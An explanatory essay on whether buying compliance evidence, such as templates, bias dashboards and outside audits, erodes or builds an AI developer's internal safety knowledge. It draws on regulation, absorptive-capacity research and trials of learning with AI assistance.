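# What happens to internal safety knowledge when compliance evidence is outsourced

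## Compliance evidence and the parts of it a developer can buy

Compliance evidence is the documents, test results, reports and certificates a company uses to show that it meets a law, a standard or a customer's demand. Before buying software, a bank may want an accountant's report on how the seller protects data. Under European law, the developer of an AI system that ranks job applicants will soon need a technical file on how the system works. Producing this evidence is slow, and a sizeable industry now does some or nearly all of the work for a fee.

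Internal safety knowledge is what a developer's own staff know about how a system works, how it fails, and what to do when it does. It overlaps with compliance evidence, since someone has to understand a system to describe it accurately. But a company can hold a full set of certificates that hardly any of its staff could explain, or know its product very well and have almost nothing documented.

A company can produce compliance evidence in-house with its own staff, co-source it by having them work with outside specialists, or outsource almost all of the work to another firm. People disagree about how this choice affects the company's internal safety knowledge. Buying evidence might free engineers from form-filling and bring in expertise they lack, but it might also remove work that would have taught them how their own system behaves.

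### Who does what

Compliance evidence involves five parties. The developer builds the system and must provide evidence that it complies. A vendor helps prepare that evidence, for instance by drafting policies or extracting logs from the developer's software. An assessor tests the evidence by reading documents, sampling records and questioning staff. A certifier signs the result, and a customer or regulator relies on the signature, usually without inspecting the system.

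One organisation often fills several of these roles. According to YesPress's *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, a software company that needed a security report used to buy a tracking tool, hire a separate consultant to prepare, and then bring in an auditor, who often turned up at the end and rejected half the evidence. Thoropass, a New York company, sells the software and also runs the accounting firm that does the audit. That saves time, but it means the same company helps prepare the evidence and judges it. Companies also have their own assessors. Internal audit checks a company's controls and reports to its board, although an outside firm may staff it.

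### What the main regimes require

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law concerns financial reporting, and it is relevant to AI developers mainly as a precedent, because listed companies have been subject to it, and have paid outsiders to help with it, for more than twenty years. It deals with internal controls. *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors, defines these roughly as procedures that give reasonable assurance that people follow company policy. One example is a rule that nobody may both approve an invoice and pay it.

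SOX makes management personally answerable for these controls. Section 404 (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*) requires every annual report to state that management is responsible for the controls and to give management's assessment of whether they worked at the end of the year. The company's accounting firm then reports on that assessment. Under section 302 (GovInfo), the officers who sign must also disclose any material weakness, a control flaw serious enough that the company might not catch a major error in its accounts in time. Controls with even one material weakness cannot be judged "effective", and under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5* a weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no error. The law therefore judges the controls separately from the accuracy of the accounts, much as one might assess a developer's understanding of a system separately from the system's accident record.

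Many companies may soon no longer need an outside auditor's signature. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has proposed to require it only from the largest listed companies and to raise the threshold for that group from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares, as Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. Management at every public company would still have to make its own assessment, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

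A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's security controls. Business customers demand it, though no statute does. The company describes its system and its controls, then gives the accountant evidence that the controls ran, such as access logs and records of who approved a software change. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers how they operated over a period, usually several months.

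ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards for management systems, including ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, audit a company's policies, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews, and issue the certificate. The certificate covers the company's system for managing a risk, not the safety of a given product. Researchers on certification use "internalisation" for daily use of a standard's practices, rather than just holding the certificate, and "decoupling" for a gap between what a company's formal documents describe and what it does.

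The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organisations that handle personal data to be able to demonstrate that they comply. In practice, they must keep a register of what they do with the data and write an impact assessment before risky uses. Some must also appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on compliance and monitors it. The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor, so the law lets a company buy in the person whose job is to know whether it complies. Changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* came out in 2026.

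The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring safety knowledge directly. It sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, scoring credit and grading exams. Those duties apply to many of these systems from December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings. Many of the items are factual, such as version numbers and hardware. Others call for judgement: the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices, trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

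Who checks the file depends on the system's use. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, the Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", in which the developer assesses itself. For other uses, a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products, may examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, as the Commission's *Annex VII* sets out. So a developer of recruitment software that pays for an outside assessment generally does so by choice or because a customer insists. Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, points out that the Act prescribes what a company must do without specifying who within it must do it. The work may well fall to a compliance officer or an in-house lawyer who did not build the system.

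### Three purchases

Suppose a small company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a European customer wants to see its AI Act paperwork. The company could buy ready-made documentation, meaning policies, risk lists or technical files that a vendor writes in advance and the developer adopts with little change. AI has made these products more tailored than the old binders of templates. *Article 11*, from the small vendor EU AI Act Compliance Pack Generator, describes a service in which the developer enters details of its system and a language model turns them into the technical file, the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity (the developer's formal statement that it complies). The documents arrive as PDFs in one download.

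That leaves the staff to supply the details, review the drafts and sign. The vendor argues that the process will expose whatever the company does not know or has never written down. This is believable for questions such as which datasets went into training, which a team cannot answer if it does not know. It is less believable for the list of foreseeable risks, because a fluent model can write a respectable list for any recruitment tool from the text of the law alone, without anyone at the company having thought about it. Regulators also provide forms. The Commission has to produce a simplified documentation form for smaller firms, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives it until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for developers' plans to monitor systems after release. Who fills in a form probably matters more for the company's knowledge than who issued it.

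The company could also buy a bias dashboard, which is software that computes and displays differences in a system's results between groups of people. A common measure is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool shortlists 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the impact ratio for women is

0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

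The vendor calculates the ratio, draws the charts and perhaps sends an alert when the ratio falls. The developer's staff must decide which groups and which outcome to count, and they must obtain the data. Obtaining it is delicate because comparing groups requires data on who belongs to each, and European law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and health. Regulation 2026/1744 widened an existing exception, so that companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI, may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Staff must also find out why the ratio is 0.6, since skewed training data, a penalty on career breaks or a difference between the two pools of applicants could each produce the same number.

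Lastly, the developer could commission an outside assessment, which is an evaluation, audit or review by people it does not employ. The assessors choose tests or samples, examine the system or its paperwork, and write up their findings. The developer's staff give access, answer questions, dispute mistakes and fix the problems the assessors find. Some learning happens in the process, but it is not obvious who learns. Accounting researchers use the term "knowledge spillover" when learning from one task improves another, as when an auditor learns about a client by doing other work for it. In that example the auditor learns, but the client does not necessarily.

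All three purchases still require the developer to have enough in-house expertise to specify, question and accept the outsourced work. This is retained competence, and nuclear regulators call a company that has it an "intelligent customer". Somebody at the recruitment company has to be able to notice when a risk list or an impact ratio is wrong.

### Four kinds of knowledge, and why paper holds only some of them

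"Safety knowledge" is too broad a term for tracking what a company loses. The recruitment tool's engineers, for example, know how they built it, including the parts they prefer not to change. They also know where it fails. It might misread CVs laid out in two columns, a flaw the company accepted because a human recruiter at each customer reads every low-ranked application. When something breaks, a few people know who can restore last week's version and which customers to call.

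A company can lose these kinds of knowledge separately. If the engineers who trained the model leave, the company may still have excellent test results on a system nobody can repair. The engineers may understand the code but not know what errors the system tends to make if an outside firm does all the testing. The reason for accepting a risk is perhaps the easiest to lose, because its loss causes no visible failure. The two-column flaw becomes dangerous once a customer switches off the human review, and only someone who remembers why the company tolerated the flaw will connect the two.

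The documentation the AI Act requires covers some of the four more fully than others. In the table below, the middle column follows *Annex IV*, and the right-hand column is a guess at what that documentation would usually leave out.

| Kind of knowledge | What the file must contain | What it would usually leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the team built the system | Development steps, data sources, architecture, key design choices with their rationale | Designs the team tried and dropped; which parts are fragile |
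| Where it fails | Limits, accuracy for specific groups, signed test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Early signs of trouble that staff recognise by experience |
| Why the company accepted a risk | Trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements; the risk management system | Who objected, and what would change the decision |
| How to respond to an incident | The system for evaluating performance after release | Who acts first, and how, at two in the morning |

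*Annex IV* has no separate heading for incident response, and the Act covers reporting of serious incidents in another article. The reasons for accepting risks are better recorded in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case makes the assumption about human review explicit, so a reader can check whether it still holds.

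Even a thorough file answers only the questions that its writers thought of or the form included. Some skills can't be written down. An engineer may be able to tell from the shape of a graph that a model has gone wrong without being able to state the rule. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Files also go out of date. Lewis Carhart, chief executive of the compliance company Comp AI, gives the example of a firm that deploys an AI agent with access to customer data two weeks after finishing its SOC 2 audit (Dina, 2026, *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*). The audit remains valid but doesn't cover the agent. A document is also useful only to someone who knows enough to understand it. Management scholars use the term absorptive capacity for the prior knowledge a firm needs to recognise and use outside knowledge. A firm that has let its specialists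 go may file an incisive assessment report without recognising its insights.

### The market in 2026

Comp AI is an example of how much compliance work vendors now do. Its AI agents write a customer's policies, list its risks, gather audit evidence, monitor controls and assess suppliers. The Miami company started in January 2025, raised $34 million in September 2026, and reports more than 1,000 customers in its own announcement (Comp AI, 2026). It now wants to move from periodic audits to continuous monitoring. This would answer Carhart's complaint about stale evidence, but the vendor's software would detect the changes, not necessarily the customer's staff.

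Other products make compliance evidence easier for engineers to reach. In August 2026 Secureframe, another compliance platform, connected its records to AI assistants, including ones that programmers already use to write code. Staff can ask an assistant in plain language which controls are failing, and can update the status of a test there (Tarre, 2026, *Secureframe launches hosted AI server for compliance*). An engineer who never opened the compliance system might now learn something from it, but could equally let the assistant update the records without looking at them.

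AI has also reached SOX work. On 5 August 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte (2026) announced a suite of AI tools for internal audit and SOX compliance, alongside its existing services in those areas. On 1 December the San Francisco start-up Petual, which has more than 50 public companies as customers, announced a $25 million funding round for software that does the routine testing of financial controls. In *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026), its founder, Snir Kodesh, says that auditors spend 80% of their time on control testing and would like to spend 20%, which would leave them more time to investigate risks. Kodesh is selling the software, but surveys also show that SOX work takes a lot of time. In a Deloitte survey from May 2026, which Grigera Naón cites, the average SOX programme took about 20,000 hours. In KPMG's *The 2025 SOX Survey*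 (2025) the average was 15,581 hours and $2.3 million, and testing the operation of one control took 16 hours, up from 12 in the 2022 financial year.

It is harder to tell how much of that work already goes to outsiders. An investor in Petual told Grigera Naón that companies are "mostly outsourcing it", but that is an impression. KPMG found that 28% of respondents' organisations used testers in lower-cost countries, who may or may not be employees. At the time of the Deloitte survey, only 4% of companies used AI to test controls, though 58% planned to.

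## Four views of what buying evidence does to a developer's knowledge

There are roughly four views of how buying compliance evidence affects a developer's own knowledge. Almost all the arguments come from privacy and employment law, bank regulation and the economics of research and development (R&D) rather than from AI, so applying them to an AI developer requires extrapolation, more for some than for others.

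### Buying erodes knowledge

Modern regulation often sets goals for companies and leaves them to work out how to meet them. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, noted that rules on risk, from financial risk to data security, increasingly work this way and give firms wide discretion in interpreting them. The AI Act, for example, requires a list of foreseeable unintended outcomes. No statute can specify what those are for one company's CV-ranking tool, so someone has to think through how the tool could go wrong. On the erosion view, a company gets much of its safety knowledge from this thinking, and it outsources that thinking when it buys the finished list.

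Bamberger, a legal scholar, traced how that happens in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), which examines the automated systems that financial firms use to manage risk. Caroline Bradley describes the steps in her review for the legal journal Jotwell. Programmers turn a flexible principle into a fixed rule, because they have to choose an interpretation before they can write the code. Other specialists contribute to the system, and the groups communicate imperfectly. Managers then apply the law as it is coded in the program, perhaps without fully understanding what the coding changed. Regulators cannot see these choices either. Bamberger concluded that these systems can themselves create risk.

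In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) looked for something similar in privacy compliance by interviewing engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and vendor executives and attending product demonstrations. Waldman's short account of the research in ProMarket, *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, describes a booming market. The International Association of Privacy Professionals profiled 51 vendors in 2017 and 192 in its next report. One of them, JLINC Labs, had 13 employees and no lawyers, and advertised that its software made it easy to comply with any data-related law. Almost 72% of vendors at some point claimed that their products achieved GDPR compliance in general, although most of the products addressed no more than two or three of the law's requirements. The tools cover the parts of a law that engineers can code, and a buyer who believes the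 advertising has no reason to think about the rest.

The same thing could happen with a bias dashboard. The vendor has to ship it with default settings for which groups to compare, which outcome to count, and perhaps when a light turns green, such as when the impact ratio is above 0.8. The recruitment company can change these settings, and its engineers may well argue about them in the first month. Two years later, the company treats a green light as the definition of "fair", and the newer engineers have never discussed the settings. If a customer then asks why 0.8 is good enough, the company can only answer that it was the vendor's default.

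Waldman expects small companies to be more exposed. A large company can investigate vendors, test products before buying and use its bargaining power to have them adapted. A small one mostly accepts the product as sold, including whatever interpretation of the law is built into it.

This research shows that vendors make judgements on their customers' behalf, but not that the customers used to make better ones, since Waldman had no record of what their staff understood before the customers bought anything. Waldman and Bamberger were mainly concerned with the public's loss of control over how companies apply the law. It is reasonable to infer from their work that a company's engineers lose knowledge too, but neither tested this.

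### Buying adds knowledge

The opposite view has no classic text. Vendors predictably hold it, but so do some researchers who want AI companies to bring in more outsiders.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare in-house, co-sourced and outsourced internal audit for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. One reason they give for using an outside firm is that it has seen other companies. It brings established methods, documentation standards and a sense of what goes wrong elsewhere, and may be well ahead of a young AI company in these respects. It can also start quickly, while an in-house team takes time to build.

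Outsourcing also can't erode knowledge that a developer never had. A recruitment start-up with eight employees may never have had a statistician or a lawyer. For that company, a bias dashboard replaces no existing measurement, and a mediocre list of risks may be the first that anybody there has read. Waldman accepts that vendors with expertise can do things that start-ups cannot do in-house, but says problems start when the vendor's product builds in a particular interpretation of the law.

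Outside reviewers can also bring out knowledge that some employees have but senior management and the board lack. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should have an independent party check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. They point out that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than senior management, the board or colleagues on other projects. A reviewer can spot lapses that the company overlooks, and employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told upper management. The board would then receive a detailed report of the findings, and staff could read a lightly redacted version. On this account, the company's total knowledge may hardly change, but more of it reaches people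 who can stop a release.

Buying evidence also frees staff time. Petual's founder made this argument for auditors, and a developer could make it for engineers, who would rather test the model than fill in forms. Whether they get to do more testing depends on managers, who could move them to that work or decide that they need fewer engineers.

Automation may also help if it brings compliance closer to daily work. In *Impact of automation on compliance programmes and systems*, a roundtable hosted by the compliance software company NAVEX, one participant argued that everybody can see the value of controls more easily when they are built into existing procedures than when the compliance team runs them on its own. For the recruitment tool, that might mean a bias test that runs each time an engineer changes the model. The engineer would see the ratio fall from 0.85 to 0.7 on the afternoon of the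 change, when it is easiest to work out why. A dashboard that only the compliance officer opens would not show engineers this, which is a good reason to distinguish between products.

Gomez et al. and Homewood et al. wrote design proposals that draw on practice in other industries, so neither team observed an AI company learning from outsiders. Both describe ways such learning could fail. Gomez et al. warn that external auditors lack deep knowledge of a company's technology and safety culture, and so struggle to judge whether a control works in practice or only on paper. Homewood et al. warn that staff may censor themselves in front of the reviewer, and that wrong results could leave the company with a false sense of security. Reviews also take up staff time that buying evidence is supposed to save.

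Access limits what outsiders can learn. Gomez and colleagues write that METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, relied mainly on the AI company Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, instead of inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence. A review like that cannot easily find a fault that nobody at the company knows about. It might still teach the company something, because its staff have to state and defend assumptions they had perhaps left unspoken.

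### It depends on who is left to read the evidence

One company might learn a great deal from a bought report and another nothing. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offer the best-known explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*, although they were writing about innovation. They argued that some firms use outside science and inventions better than others because they have more absorptive capacity, which depends largely on what a firm already knows.

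Cohen and Levinthal start with individuals. People remember a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have, so those who know more about a subject learn more from the next thing they read about it. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. Brief exposure isn't enough, because skills that carry over to new problems take a lot of practice on related ones.

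Suppose an outside assessor reports that the recruitment tool's scores are less reliable for applicants over fifty. An engineer who remembers that the team trained the model mostly on recent graduates' CVs will see a likely cause at once. A compliance officer who doesn't know this may add the finding to a list and ask the vendor what to do.

Hiring a consultant to interpret the assessor's report would be a way to buy absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal thought has limited effect when the firm must combine it with its other activities. The person reading the report has to know the field and also the company's routines, needs and peculiarities, and much of what they need to know about the company is tacit and comes only from working there. Cohen and Levinthal quote a defence of the decision to keep Bell Labs inside the telephone company AT&T, on the grounds that its researchers had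 to understand the state of the art and also the phone system's own problems.

One well-informed employee may not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal call someone who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues a "gatekeeper", but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation. When a technology changes quickly and unpredictably, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside information, because nobody can predict where in the firm a piece of news will matter. AI is changing at least that quickly, so a developer that sends every vendor's report to one compliance officer is taking a risk, even if the officer is excellent.

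Cohen and Levinthal's most worrying idea is "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It no longer understands the signs that the field has changed, so it sees no reason to invest. And since learning builds on earlier learning, catching up gets harder every year it stays out. They add that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to recognize its value. A developer that let its testing specialists go when it signed with a vendor might therefore sincerely believe it had lost nothing.

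They also say that in-house expertise matters less when outsiders' knowledge is easy to absorb. A firm's own R&D then adds little to its ability to learn, but it matters more as the material gets harder. Most managers can understand that an impact ratio has fallen from 0.85 to 0.7, but far fewer could judge whether an assessor chose sensible tests for a model's dangerous capabilities. So a company with few in-house experts might safely buy the first kind of evidence but learn almost nothing from the second.

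This view supports a middle course between buying everything and buying nothing. Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep a chief audit executive in-house who directs outside specialists. Nuclear regulators' "intelligent customer" rule is an attempt to make something like this compulsory. Companies can also change their arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo had a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018, moved to a co-sourced one and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Monzo may have bought expertise and gradually learned to do without it, or it may simply have been able to afford more auditors as it grew. A record of who did the audits can't show which happened.

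*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited absorptive capacity in the twenty years after Cohen and Levinthal introduced it. That popularity is weak evidence that the idea applies to compliance. Cohen and Levinthal tested how R&D spending responds to incentives to learn, so they inferred the capacity from spending without observing anybody learn. Safety may be a harder case than innovation, because a firm that fails to absorb new technology will probably notice when its rivals overtake it, while a developer that fails to understand a safety report may see no consequence for years.

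### The motive matters more than the supplier

The last group doubts that outsourcing causes the problem. They think a company that only wants the certificate will learn nothing, whether it buys the evidence or produces it itself.

They can draw on the work of Lauren Edelman, a socio-legal scholar who studied why inequality at work persisted in the United States fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Waldman summarises the explanation in Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016). The Act banned discrimination without defining it. Human resources managers and in-house lawyers, whose job was to protect the employer, treated the law as a risk of lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, ran training sessions, set up complaints procedures and hired diversity officers. Some of these measures did good, but others were hollow, such as a diversity office with no power or an internal review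 board that denied every claim.

Judges then began mentioning such measures in their decisions, later treated them as relevant, and eventually sometimes accepted their mere existence as proof that a company had not discriminated. An ineffective procedure could then protect an employer in court just as well as an effective one. Edelman calls such measures "symbolic structures", and the process by which companies shape the law that governs them "legal endogeneity".

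Companies hired consultants, but employees played the central role. Waldman found the same pattern inside technology companies with their own privacy teams. One former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A former engineer at Google and Microsoft thought the privacy staff had not wanted to get in the way: "Nobody wants to stop creativity". Waldman is best known in this debate as a critic of vendors, but these interviews are some of the better evidence that a company can end up with empty paperwork without using a vendor.

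Outside assessors can take part in the same ritual. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Google had to commission independent assessments of its privacy programme. Waldman read a redacted version of an early one and found that it repeated the wording of the agency's order and cited Google's own answers as evidence. Google presumably learned very little from it. Someone who blames the motive would say this was because Google bought the assessment to satisfy an order.

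If a company's motive determines how much it knows about its systems, outsourcing could look harmful without being so. Companies that only want a certificate will look for the cheapest way to get one, often a vendor with ready-made documentation, while companies that are curious about their systems will want their engineers involved. A survey of both would show that the buyers knew less, but they would have known less before they bought anything.

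Edelman was studying equality, however, and a manager who sets up a sham complaints procedure may still know exactly how the company treats women. The argument that hollow measures lead to ignorance also depends on the assumption that people rarely look for faults they do not intend to fix. That assumption seems right for AI systems, because many of their faults show up only when somebody tests for them.

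Buying evidence may also change a company's motive. Waldman describes vendors that sell their products as protection against fines and lawsuits, and eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman interviewed on this point agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A company might buy its first compliance tool to understand its systems, and after a few years care mostly about a clean audit, because that is what the tool measures. If so, buying evidence does cause the damage. But Waldman grants that the threat of a fine can also get executives to take privacy seriously when they otherwise would not.

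### What each view predicts

Suppose the recruitment company moves from writing its own compliance evidence to buying most of it, and a researcher interviews its engineers every year.

| View | What the interviews would find | Which companies change most | What would count against the view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying erodes knowledge | Staff explain less each year, starting with why the company accepted certain risks | Small ones, which take products as they come | Long-standing buyers explain their systems as well as companies that write their own files |
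| Buying adds knowledge | Staff know about faults they had missed, and managers know what only engineers knew before | Small and young ones with no specialists | Staff cannot recall or use what the outsiders found |
| Retained competence decides | Learning if specialists remain, decline if they leave | Those that cut specialists after buying, above all where the evidence is hard to understand | Companies with and without specialists learn equally |
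| Motive decides | No change unless the company's reasons for complying change | None, because of the purchase alone | Knowledge shifts when only the supplier changes |

Nobody seems to have run this study, and weaker evidence often fits more than one view. For example, a one-off survey that found less knowledge among buyers would fit both the erosion view and the motive view. Separating the two would require studying companies that changed supplier for some unrelated reason, such as a vendor going bankrupt.

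The erosion and added-knowledge views could both be right about the same company at different times. It might learn a lot from its first outside assessment, then slowly lose knowledge once the reports become routine. The erosion and competence views predict similar harm if buying evidence leads a company to dismiss its specialists, but they differ if the company keeps them. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that such a company will do fine, while the strict erosion view predicts that its specialists will get rusty once the vendor makes the judgements. The erosion view seems partly right to the extent that understanding takes practice, but specialists who spend their days testing the system get plenty of practice without writing a compliance file.

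Six questions divide the views:

- Does writing a technical file teach the writer anything, as it must if a company loses knowledge by no longer writing one?
- Do bought dashboards and audits teach engineers why their system fails, or only that a number is too low?
- When outside assessors learn something about a system, does the developer still know it after they leave?
- Do companies that outsource know less because they outsource, or because they wanted only the certificate to begin with?
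- Can a rule that keeps a company responsible for outsourced work also make it keep the people who understand that work?
- Can a company that has bought hollow evidence find out before an accident does it for them?

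## Does writing the documents create the understanding?

### What the writer learns, and what the team already knows

The erosion view assumes that writing a technical file teaches the writer something. The usual argument is that people can work on a system for years with only a vague sense of its weaknesses. An engineer on the recruitment tool might know that it "struggles with unusual CVs". Writing that down for a customer who will rely on it raises questions such as which CVs, how often, and how anybody knows. Some of these have no answer yet, so the engineer has to investigate.

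*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, holds that the rigour that goes into making the argument matters more than the resulting diagram. It contains a worked example but tells readers not to use it as a template. In the example, the writer starts by claiming that an aircraft is acceptably safe, and soon has to decide which aircraft (some in the same fleet carry extra equipment) and for which operations. Once the operations are written down, it is easier to notice when somebody proposes one that the argument doesn't cover.

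Many engineers would reply that they already know all this. They learned from a customer complaint that the tool misreads two-column CVs, and then they added a test. The test runs whenever the code changes and fails if the problem comes back, which a paragraph in a PDF can't do. The reasons for their design choices are in code comments and in the memories of the people who argued about them. On this view, the technical file only reports what the team knows, so a company can pay someone else to write it without losing that knowledge.

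This reply has gaps. Tests cover only the failures that someone has already experienced or imagined. Code shows what the team did but rarely what it decided against. And "the team knows" often means that one person knows. A hired writer could fix the last two problems by interviewing the staff, perhaps better than the staff would. Of these gaps, only the untested failures give the engineers something new to learn from the file.

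Machine-learning researchers have designed standard documentation forms, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models. Blank fields are easy to count, but a completed field could come from a week's investigation or be copied from the previous form. To find out whether filling in the forms taught the writers anything, researchers would have to test the writers' knowledge before and after.

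### One risk, written twice

Take a lender that builds its own model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default on a loan within a year. The model's technical file needs an entry on foreseeable risks. A compliance officer takes the first version from a vendor's template:

> The system may be less accurate for some groups of applicants. The company reduces this risk through representative training data, regular monitoring and human oversight.

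This may well be true. It would be about equally true of any other lender's model.

For the second version, the engineers try the model on 20,000 old loans, which staff approved before the company had a model. It predicts that 5% of the borrowers will default, and 5% did. Then the engineers split the borrowers by length of credit history. For the 1,000 with less than a year of history, the model predicts 120 defaults, but there were only 80. If the true rate were 12%, chance would typically move the result for 1,000 loans by about one percentage point,

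√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010,

so a gap of four points is almost certainly a real error. It matters because the lender plans to refuse anybody whose predicted risk is above 10%. These borrowers really default at a rate of 8%, so the lender would turn away many people whose business it wants. One engineer then remembers that the software fills in missing payment records with zeros. The model may be treating a person with no history as a person who has never paid a bill on time. The new entry reads:

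> For applicants with under a year of credit history, the model overstates the risk of default. It predicted that 12% of 1,000 loans would default, and 8% did. This is probably because our software records missing payment data as zero. Until we fix this, an underwriter reviews every refusal in this group. We have no repayment data on people we refused in the past, so we do not know how large the error is for them.

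| What the writer must find out | To adopt the template | To write from the team's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is affected | Nothing, since "some groups" will do | Which groups the data can separate, and which of them the model misjudges |
| How large the error is | Nothing | Predicted and actual default rates, and whether there are enough loans to trust the gap |
| Why it happens | Nothing | How the software handles missing records |
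| What it does to people | Nothing | Where the cut-off lies, and who falls on the wrong side of it |
| What the company does about it | Whether it has some kind of monitoring and human review | Whether an underwriter really looks at these refusals |
| What nobody knows yet | Nothing | Who is missing from the data |

The engineers learned more from running the test than from writing the sentences, and they could have run it without any file. But they hadn't, and having to name the groups gave them a reason to. The remark about people the company refused probably came mostly from the writing. Their absence would not have made any test fail, and somebody noticed it when trying to say exactly what the test covered.

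The lender could also have bought a vendor's form with blanks for each group's predicted and actual default rates. To fill it in, the engineers would have had to examine the same past loans. So "ready-made documentation" can have quite different effects, depending on whether the customer has to fill in a company name or a measurement.

An AI agent with access to the lender's code and loan records could probably make the comparison, find the zeros and write the second entry itself. The file would be specific, correct and useful to a regulator, but nobody at the lender would need to know about the zeros. An engineer who reviews the draft might learn about them, or might skim it and approve it without learning about them.

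### What people learn when AI does the work

The best evidence on that last point is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial of what programmers learn from unfamiliar work when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and has no obvious commercial reason to want the result they got.

The experiment had 52 participants, all programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Twenty-six of them had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer on request. The other 26 had only the instructions and web search. Everyone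 then took, without AI, a 14-question quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. A typical programmer without AI hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical programmer with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors is a large part of how the group without AI learned.

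They also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking it to fix or check their code; they took the longest and averaged 24%. Seven people asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it about what it had written, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the figures are suggestive at most. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better than people who pasted it, which seems especially relevant to paperwork. An engineer who rewords an AI-drafted risk entry may likewise understand it no better than one who pastes it in.

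The trial's findings may apply only partly to compliance files. The programmers were learning a new library, while the lender's engineers built the model they are describing, so the engineers lose less learning by handing over the draft. The trial also lasted only about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job afterwards. Shen and Tamkin didn't test help from other people, so the result is not direct evidence about hiring a consultant. They do expect more autonomous AI tools to harm learning more than a chat window does, because those tools require even less of the user. The trial is good evidence that finished work can be a poor guide to what its producer learned, and it suggests that people learn from running into errors. Writing a compliance file gives the writer that experience only if the writer also tests the system.

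Evidence on writing prose is more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings together several other trials. In one, by Fan and colleagues, with 117 participants, ChatGPT made the essays significantly better but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned about the subject. This seems to fit the worry about hollow files, since the better documents didn't reflect detectably more knowledge. It is also some evidence against the idea that writing teaches, since the people who wrote without ChatGPT didn't learn detectably more.

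In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that giving people an AI assistant raised their scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, showed the more familiar pattern, in which people did better while they had help and worse afterwards, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

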